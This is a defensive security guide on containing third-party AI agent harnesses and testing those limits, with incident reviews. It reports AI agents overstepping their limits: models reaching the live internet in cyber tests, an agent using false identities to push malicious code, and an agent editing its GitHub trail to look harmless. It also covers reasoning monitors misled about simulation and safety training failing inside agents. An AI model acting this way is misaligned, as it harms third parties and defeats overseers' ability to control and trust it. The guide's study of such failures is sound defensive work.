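A third-party harness is one that someone other than the operator wrote or runs, such as a vendor's coding agent or an open-source framework. The operator usually can't rewrite its loop, which rules out most defences that depend on where data came from. The operator can still limit the harness from outside and control what it loads.

A commercial harness needs these limits too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) found that two proprietary agent products had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents, despite stricter coding standards and reviews.

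### Limits the operator can set from outside

The most complete control is to run the whole harness, along with its hooks, plug-ins and local MCP servers, inside a boundary such as a container that the operator starts. The container keeps the operator's settings when the vendor updates the harness. The harness's built-in sandbox is weaker because it is part of the vendor's code, so a new release can change which commands it covers.

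If a container or virtual machine is impractical, the operator can at least run the harness under its own user account. The operating system then blocks the harness from reading the developer's documents, browser profile and keys, provided the permissions on those files exclude other accounts. On Linux, the firewall can also apply separate rules to that account's traffic. This takes little effort, but the harness still shares the host's kernel and can read anything open to every account. The developer and the agent also need a folder that both can write to, so the developer may still run a script that the agent left there.

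A third-party harness makes its own network connections, in addition to those the agent's commands make. It contacts the model service, and it may contact the vendor to fetch updates or send usage statistics and crash reports. The operator can route all this traffic through a proxy outside the boundary to see which addresses the harness uses and block the ones it doesn't need.

The connection to the model has to stay open, and the harness routinely sends file contents over it. An allowlist therefore can't stop the harness from sending the vendor any file it can open, so the operator has to keep confidential files outside the boundary. A proxy that decrypts traffic can at least record what the harness sends. Some harnesses accept only the vendor's own certificate and won't work through such a proxy. The operator then has to allow an unrecorded connection or choose another harness.

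The operator can also monitor system calls. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small programs to the kernel that record when a process starts another program, opens a file or makes a connection. This works without the vendor's source code or the harness's own log. The monitor has to run where the agent can't switch it off.

Finally, the operator should pin the harness to one version, which often means turning off automatic updates. Making the program's files read-only for the account that runs it prevents both the updater and the agent from changing them. Someone then has to install security fixes by hand. A pinned harness may still behave differently if the vendor changes the model, or if the harness fetches settings from the vendor when it starts.

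### What a system-call monitor can't see

Suppose the build-repair agent runs a test that opens a configuration file containing a password. The test may need the password to connect to a practice database, or hostile text in a build log may have told the model to read the file. The kernel receives the same system call in both cases. If the agent then puts the file's contents in a ticket, each of the operator's records covers a different part of the event:

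| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | A test process opened the configuration file | Why it opened the file |
| Network traffic | The sandbox sent 3,000 characters to a permitted address | Where the text came from |
| Tool calls | The agent asked to create a ticket containing the text | Whether the user wanted the ticket |
| Harness log | The request followed an instruction in a build log | What the programs it started did |

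A system-call monitor can enforce a simple rule about data, such as refusing network access to any process that has opened an untrusted file. But an ordinary harness reads the user's request, the source code and an untrusted build log in one process, and the model combines them on another company's servers. Once the harness has opened the log, the rule blocks all its later network access, even to create a ticket the user asked for. The monitor can't determine which words in the ticket came from the log. CaMeL can do so only because its own interpreter handles each value.

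The operator can make such a coarse rule more useful by having one session read untrusted logs and another create tickets, with a person or a strict program checking whatever passes between them.

A proxy for tool calls preserves more of each action's meaning. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes one that works with several third-party harnesses, including Claude Code and Cursor. The proxy compares each proposed action with the operator's rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Aravind argues that containers and virtual machines restrict the environment but can't check whether a command suits the user's task.

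Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 tool calls chosen for the purpose, and it made the expected decision on 13 of them, with an average delay of about 0.2 milliseconds. The exception was a request to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall refused it instead of asking the user, because a rule matched more paths than Aravind had intended. A script sent the calls straight to the proxy, so the test didn't involve a model or an attacker.

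As with a tool-call gateway, the sandbox has to limit any built-in tools whose calls don't pass through the proxy. The operator should use the sandbox to block anything that is never acceptable, such as reading the developer's keys, and the proxy to control actions that are acceptable only in some tasks.

### Settings that take effect before consent

Pinning the harness's code isn't enough if its settings can change. Google Cloud explains that a coding agent's configuration files define its permissions, its connections to tools and outside services, and what it executes. The operator should treat these files, and any extensions, as part of the harness. Configuration files often come with a project that a stranger wrote, and developers may copy them between projects without reading them closely.

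Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code in Claude Code before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings defined a hook. Claude Code read those settings as it started, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the hook ran automatically. In the other two cases, Claude Code also parsed input from the folder before asking.

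Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before parsing or running the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting local connections like requests from the internet. An operator evaluating a harness can ask its vendor exactly what the program reads before the trust prompt appears.

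Even if a harness waits to read a project's settings until the developer trusts the project, the developer may not know what they are agreeing to. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines the period between the developer's decision to trust a project and their first request. It reports that in Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS, a project's settings could cause the harness to start a program supplied by the project, without any response from the model or approval of a shell command.

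Codex already had a second check for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has hashed each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews that definition, unless an organisation manages the hook centrally. But the hash doesn't cover the contents of a script that the definition names, so someone can change the script without triggering another review. The check also doesn't apply to other settings that start programs, and Datadog Security Labs used one of those. Datadog argues that no list of dangerous settings can be complete, because any program may execute a value in its environment.

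Before version 0.122.0, Codex could load hooks from projects the user hadn't trusted, so an operator who has pinned an older version should update.

Datadog recommends that developers treat trusting a project like running its set-up script. It advises them to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, even if a quick review finds nothing wrong. Datadog sells software that detects these attacks, but an operator can follow this advice without buying it. For regularly used projects, the operator can store hashes of the approved settings, extensions and scripts, and have a program outside the agent's control check the current files against them before each launch.

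The timing of an event can restore some of the meaning that a system-call monitor loses. Datadog recommends paying particular attention to programs from the workspace that start before the user has typed anything, because no user request can explain them. Harnesses also start legitimate programs at that stage, so Datadog combines the timing with the program's location, parent process and environment to reduce false alarms.

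Saved notes can also carry an attack from one session to the next. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions. If hostile text gets into an agent's memory, its project instructions or the saved data of a scheduled agent, the harness reloads the text each time it starts. Pinning the harness doesn't help, because it fixes only the code and the attack is in the saved data. The operator can start each unattended session from a reviewed copy of this data and have someone check any changes before they become permanent.

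### A vendor's loop with the operator's sandbox

When a harness runs on the vendor's servers, the operator can confine only the part of the system that runs on its own side. Anthropic says that with self-hosted sandboxes in Managed Agents, the agent's code, files and network traffic never leave the customer's environment. However, the model has to read the results of its tool calls, and Anthropic's session log records every call and result. If a command prints a confidential file, the file's contents go to Anthropic.

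This table shows who controls each part in this arrangement. The last column gives the worst case, in which an attacker controls the loop or the vendor makes a bad change to it.

| Part | Who holds it | What the loop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Operator | Read or change any file that its commands can open |
| Execution | Operator | Run any program available in the sandbox |
| Sandbox network | Operator | Connect to any permitted address |
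| Context | Vendor | Add, remove or reword instructions before the model reads them |
| Orchestration | Vendor | Skip approvals, start more sessions or call remote tools directly |
| Session log | Vendor | Omit an action or record it wrongly |
| Updates | Vendor | Change any vendor-held part without the operator's review |

The operator's file and network limits still hold against a compromised loop, because the loop can only send requests to the sandbox. An approval step that the vendor's service enforces doesn't offer the same protection. If an action would be unacceptable without approval, the operator should also block it in the sandbox or at the service it affects.

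Credentials need to be counted separately. After the two repairs in the build-repair example, the agent could reach five resources. Suppose the company also stores other agents' keys to three unrelated services in the vendor's vault. Anthropic requires a signed token to retrieve a credential. If that check works, an attacker who controls only this session's loop should reach only the five resources. But an attacker who controls the vendor's whole service might reach all eight. The company could bring the number back to five by keeping the other keys on its own servers and offering those services as tools that its own program runs.

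A hosted service may also change an agent's context by design. Managed Agents has a scheduled process called Dreaming that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and revises the stored memories. This can help an agent stop repeating mistakes, but the memories it reads today may differ from the ones an operator reviewed last week. If a past session contained hostile text, Dreaming might carry that text into the agent's memory.

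The operator can check some of the vendor's records independently. The operator's worker receives the name and arguments of each sandbox tool call, so it can refuse calls that break the operator's rules and keep a log that the vendor can't edit. The operator can compare this log with the vendor's to find missing or altered entries. Calls that go directly from the vendor to a remote tool never reach the worker, so the operator has to look for them in the remote service's logs.

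### The same model in different harnesses

A model that behaves safely in one harness may not in another. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training doesn't fully carry over once a harness gives it tools, memory and autonomy. It also found that models often refuse a hacking task when asked directly but carry it out within an agent built for such work. The survey combines experiments with different designs, most of which used OpenAI's GPT models. It is good evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in general.

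In the undefended runs of Lin and colleagues' SafeHarness tests, which used the same model and tasks, attacks succeeded 9.8 percentage points less often in the loop with a reviewing agent than in the simple loop. But the share of tasks that got a meaningful response was also about 9 points lower, so some attacks may have failed because the agent did less. Lin and colleagues designed the tests to measure their defence, not to compare loops, and other differences between the set-ups may also have contributed.

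The effect also depends on the model. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL helped GPT-4.1 far more than GPT-5.5, so an operator can't assume that a harness that protects one model well will protect another equally well.

The harness also determines which actions an agent can take, and modes with the same name can differ greatly, as Plan mode does between OpenCode and Gemini CLI. An operator who changes the harness should therefore test the new combination and recalculate its effective reach, even if the model stays the same.

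### Who controlled the test environments

An operator can also lose track of a boundary when another company builds the sandbox. In summer 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into real organisations' systems. The developers had intended the tests to run without internet access. The tests involved Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks to measure how well AI models can attack computers.

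Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives the most detail about who controlled what. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about the misconfiguration. It didn't say which company had configured the internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration inside the third party's environment.

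Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News. NPR (2026) reports that Irregular set up the sandboxes for both Anthropic and Meta. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Irregular was running the tests and that a misconfiguration in the testing environment let models reach the internet.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that its engineers built the main scenario and gave the fictional target a name that turned out to match a real domain. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional and describes all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that its first customer reported on 30 July. A critic quoted by The Record objected that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. For an operator, the shared cause matters more, because one supplier's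 mistake exposed models from several developers.

The developers had also made decisions that depended on the boundary. Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, but it hadn't adequately checked the containment.

Hiring a specialist didn't end the developers' responsibility. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about Meta's own sandboxing, monitoring and decisions to reduce safeguards, even though Meta had attributed the mistake to Irregular. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is the right approach for any operator, because the operator decides which model to run even if a supplier controls the boundary around it.

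Reading transcripts was a poor way to find the fault. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at one in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an incident. Directly checking each environment's internet access would have been much quicker, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

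Incomplete records made the later investigation harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It found a fourth incident in that set in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A reliable record of each environment's network access would have narrowed the search from the start.

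Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it said the incidents were closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In a later assessment, it found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

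One of Anthropic's later tests shows an advantage of monitoring at a lower level. New monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led those monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network monitor can't be misled this way because it can't read the reasoning. If a sandbox should have no internet access, any outgoing connection is a fault, regardless of the model's explanation.

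Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. An operator that uses someone else's sandbox can ask for the same documentation, including who sets each limit and who checks it. The operator should also check the network limits for itself, from inside the sandbox, before the agent starts.

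## Testing whether the agent is contained

An operator should run several tests before giving an agent real work, including checking the network limits from inside the sandbox. Settings and documentation describe what a boundary should do, but they can be wrong. After its models reached the internet from Irregular's test environments, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every cyber evaluation.

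### Writing claims that can fail

The claim "the agent is isolated" is too vague to test. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a sandbox mode that Amazon's cloud business said provided complete isolation, though programs inside could still look up public domain names. A researcher showed that these lookups could carry data in both directions, and Amazon decided to change the description instead of the sandbox. Testing domain name lookups would have disproved a more precise claim, such as "no program in the sandbox can exchange data with a server outside it".

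The operator can take the claims from the control inventory. Each claim needs a harmless action that the boundary should refuse and a similar action that should succeed. Here are some for the build-repair agent, after the company has narrowed its access:

| Claim | Action that should fail | Action that should work |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands can't read the developer's documents | Open a dummy file among the documents | Open a file in the workspace |
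| The sandbox can reach only the package proxy | Contact a test server that the company owns | Download an approved package |
| The package proxy can't publish | Publish an empty package to a test registry | Download from the same registry |
| The code-hosting tool can change only one repository | Propose a change to an empty test repository | Propose a change to the repository under repair |
| The ticket tool can write only to "builds" | Create a ticket in an empty test project | Create a ticket in "builds" |
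| The editor doesn't run programs that the agent names | Name a program that only records that it ran | Open the project in the editor |

The last column matters because a sandbox with a broken network connection would otherwise pass every network test. Each action also has to go through the channel named in its claim, because a test run from the shell can't show what the ticket tool would do.

Some actions are too risky to attempt even on a test system. For these, *SandboxEval* (2025), a set of tests for environments that run untrusted code, checks a program's access rights and infers what the program could do to the files. This is safer than attempting the action but less conclusive, since the operating system may let a program open a file for writing and then refuse the write. Trying to write to a dummy file shows whether the write is allowed.

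In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault with 16 probes, and each gave the result they had written down beforehand. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no key, which showed that the vault was adding one. In the same experiment, the code contacted two services that send back whatever they receive, and no key appeared in the replies.

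One connection failed during the test because the vault put the key in a header, while the service expected it in a different part of the request. The service refused the request, but the key stayed hidden. Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes the vault, and they didn't test redirects or a hostile destination, so their perfect score is less reliable than their method.

A list of claims covers only the escape routes that someone thought of. Anthropic therefore also asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

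### Planting secrets and breaking parts on purpose

A canary is a fake password or key that the operator plants to see where it goes. The operator should put a different one in each place the agent shouldn't be able to read, so that a leaked value identifies its source. After a test session, the operator searches the conversation, the agent's notes, new tickets and outgoing traffic for each value.

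An exact search misses a secret that the agent has encoded or split up. The operator can also use fake keys that trigger an alert when anyone tries them, which will catch some of these leaks. No real secret should be present during the test.

The next step is to switch off one layer at a time, in a disposable copy of the system. Suppose the build-repair agent has network rules in its sandbox and a firewall around the machine, and the operator tries to contact the forbidden test server:

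| Sandbox rules | Firewall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refused |
| Off | On | Refused |
| On | Off | Connected |

The third test shows that the sandbox rules never blocked this connection, so the company had one working layer instead of two, even though the system appeared sound with both on. *Apache Magpie's Secure agent setup*, a guide to a four-layer configuration for coding agents, treats this kind of failure as a debugging task. When the system unexpectedly allows an action, the developer follows the call through the layers to find the one that should have blocked it.

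The operator should then check that the agent's action fails when a safeguard isn't working. To do this, the operator should stop the proxy, damage a copy of the policy file and leave an approval request unanswered, checking the result each time. Claude Code's built-in sandbox would fail such a test because, by default, it lets commands run unconfined if it can't start.

Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, recommends in a column for SC Media that teams test what the agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails, and confirm that they can revoke its credentials and shut it down. An operator can do both in one session by blocking a task, watching what the agent tries next, then timing how long it takes to stop the agent.

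### CrowdStrike's seven layers

*CrowdStrike's Secure Agent Harness Execution* (August 2026) is detailed enough to use as a specification for such tests. CrowdStrike, a security company, runs agents that look for vulnerabilities and simulate attacks. It confines them with seven layers:

| Layer | What it does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network | Blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations | Outermost of four nested boundaries |
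| 2. Virtual machine | Keeps the harness off staff computers and shared hosts | Inside layer 1 |
| 3. Containers | Separate the agent's work from the harness and filter system calls | Inside layer 2 |
| 4. Process sandbox | Limits files and network addresses, and keeps credentials outside | Inside layer 3 |
| 5. Tool-call gateway | Checks the tool, its arguments and the amount of data | MCP tool calls only |
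| 6. Command policy | Allows, refuses or refers each command to a person | Shell commands only |
| 7. Resource limits | Cap requests, running time and spending | All the other layers |

A shell command that tries to contact an outside server has to pass the command policy and then all four nested boundaries. A tool call has to pass the gateway instead of the command policy. CrowdStrike admits that the command policy and the gateway don't back each other up, and that an agent could bypass both through a channel nobody anticipated. It requires a new check before it approves a harness with a new channel.

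CrowdStrike admits other limitations. The command policy matches known patterns, so an unusual command may get past it. An attack on the kernel may defeat the process sandbox. Resource limits restrict how much an agent does, whether the job is harmful or legitimate. Human approval depends on people reading what they approve. Some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so an operator who copies the design has to test the configuration they actually use.

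CrowdStrike argues that an agent that defeats one channel check still can't escape, because the four boundaries apply to every channel. This is true for code that runs inside the boundaries, but if the gateway wrongly lets through a request to a permitted remote service, that service acts on its own machines, where the boundaries don't apply.

CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped, but it sells security products, including some for agents. It doesn't say how many runs the claim covers, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The claim also leaves out any escape that CrowdStrike's monitors missed.

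### Scoring each layer from 0 to 4

A public scoring scheme can help an operator compare such designs. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post on its creator's blog, introduces a project whose full rules and product scores are in a GitHub repository. The project dates from March 2026 and is still at version 1.0, pending community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, which differ from CrowdStrike's, and scores the strength of each:

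| Score | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The confined program can get around it | Proxy settings that a program may ignore |
| 2 | Separate software that the operator can reconfigure | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel, with limits that nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock file rules |
| 4 | Structural, because the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

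A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely the operator can adjust the layer. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, caps a limit's strength at 1 if a program has any way to escape it. The published scores omit this cap if the operator can block the escape, because they describe the strongest configuration a product offers.

That makes a big difference for Claude Code, which can retry a failed command outside its sandbox. The table gives its published strength scores and a stricter version that applies the cap while retries are possible:

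| Layer | Published | With retries possible | Reason for the stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 3 | 1 | A retried command runs on the host |
| Resource limits | Not addressed | Not addressed | No change |
| Files | 3 | 1 | A retried command has the user's access |
| Network | 3 | 1 | A retried command can connect directly |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | Commands could already read secrets |
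| Control of actions | 2 | 2 | The permission rules still apply |
| Records | 2 | 2 | The harness still records commands |

The guide counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, and as partly addressed if any of them does. Claude Code's published scores are 3, 3 and 1, so it partly addresses data theft. A single setting lowers three layers at once, and with scores of 1, 1 and 1, data theft isn't addressed at all.

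The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the higher strength at each layer. Adding the sandbox nono to Claude Code raises the credentials score from 1 to 3. This method is good for finding gaps, but it assumes that the stronger product covers everything the weaker one left open. If nono hides a key but the developer leaves a copy in the workspace, the agent can still read the copy.

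The guide therefore recommends testing the combined system with the project's program, ast-probe, which runs inside the sandbox and tests each layer without doing damage. For example, it tries to open protected files for writing but writes nothing. It can't score credentials if there are none to find, which is another reason to plant dummy ones. It also can't detect logging outside the sandbox or test tools that run on the host.

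Most of the published scores come from documentation, not from such tests. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder tried to score OpenAI's July test environment from public statements. A 2 seemed right for the network, but OpenAI's first account didn't describe the isolation mechanism, resource limits or file limits well enough to score. The chief executive also objects that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

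### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Defence in depth means using several layers so that one can stop what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. Two layers that each fail 5% of the time would fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

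Now suppose that 2% of the time a shared fault, such as a wrong configuration file, disables both layers. Each layer still fails 5% of the time overall, so in the remaining 98% of cases it must fail about 3.06% of the time. If those remaining failures are independent, then:

chance that both fail = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1%

That is more than eight times the 0.25% from simple multiplication. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the chance only to about 2.0%. Adding more layers can't bring it below 2% while the shared fault disables them all.

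Systems developed independently can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether different checks miss the same agent actions, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

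Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. For two layers with the same failure rate, the formula is:

equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) ÷ ln(failure rate of one layer)

For the two judges, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

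Most of the actions Yang tested came from collections that the developers had used to improve the rules, and none came from an attacker who adapted to the checks. On a separate collection, the rules missed 52.9%. The results support combining different kinds of check, but they don't show that another system would have the same 1.3% failure rate.

To find shared faults, the operator can list what each layer depends on, including its kernel, settings, administrator account and supplier. In CrowdStrike's design, for example, ordinary containers and the process sandbox both rely on the virtual machine's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could defeat both, leaving the virtual machine and the network limits to contain the agent. The operator should test what happens when a shared dependency fails, as well as when each layer fails.

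### What 122 runs can establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described one of its own tests in *AISI's Incident Report*. Seven models attempted cyber challenges in a total of 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

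In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents didn't escape from their virtual machines, so the test measured what they did with open internet access, not how often a boundary failed. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but not that the agents attacked real targets without it. AISI says it had once judged the risk acceptable and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

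Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. Neither condition holds, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so one run could make another more likely to go wrong.

The rate also differed by model. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 was 21%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 36% under the same assumptions. The overall rate of 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

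Suppose instead that there had been no unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance of 122 clean runs to 5%:

(1 − p)¹²² = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.4%

A failure rate of 2.4% would still produce about 24 failures in 1,000 runs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

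Even then, the result would apply only to similar tasks. An attacker can keep changing an input until it works, then reuse it. A system with no failures in 122 ordinary runs may therefore fail on most attempts once an attacker has found the right input. The result also doesn't transfer to another harness, which may offer different tools, permissions or opportunities to retry.

The task also affects how often agents misbehave. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Operators should include blocked and impossible tasks in their tests, because agents will also meet them in ordinary work.

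Repeated runs help estimate what an agent tends to do, but one deliberate connection attempt is a better test of a fixed boundary such as a firewall rule.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

To judge these tests, the operator needs a record that the agent can't change. During the AISI incident, after someone challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier public activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. It didn't edit AISI's logs, but an agent with write access to its own log could falsify that too, and an attacker who controlled the agent would have even more reason to do so.

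CrowdStrike keeps its log in a supervising process outside the sandbox. New entries can only go at the end, and the log is chained. In a typical chained log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a later change to an old entry breaks the chain. This protects the record from the agent, but someone who controls the supervisor could write a new chain. The operator can guard against that by continually copying the entries to another machine under a different administrator.

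Monitors also need to be separate from the agent. If the agent can stop the monitor, change its rules or choose which events it receives, a lack of alerts is no evidence of safety. Network monitoring should therefore run at a point that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

A monitor also has to act in time. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action while a run is in progress. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

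The operator can test the records and monitors along with the boundaries. Each forbidden action should leave an entry in the outside log, and serious ones should alert someone with the authority to stop the agent. The operator can then switch off the logging service to check its effect on the agent. An agent with access to anything valuable should stop working until the service returns. This requirement makes the agent less reliable, but without it an attacker could disable the log and then act unrecorded.

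### Repeating the tests

A passing result applies only to the versions and settings the operator tested. CrowdStrike runs an automated regression suite, a fixed set of tests that shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. An operator should run such a suite after every update to the harness, tools, sandbox image or model, and after any change to permissions or the allowlist. The suite should also run on a schedule, because a vendor may update a hosted harness without notice.

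The operator should add a test to the suite for each failure found in testing or real use. The test should cover the route as well as the flaw. OpenAI's package service would have passed a test for the flaw fixed in early July, even though it could still reach the open internet. Testing for that access would have exposed the problem before the agents used the service again.
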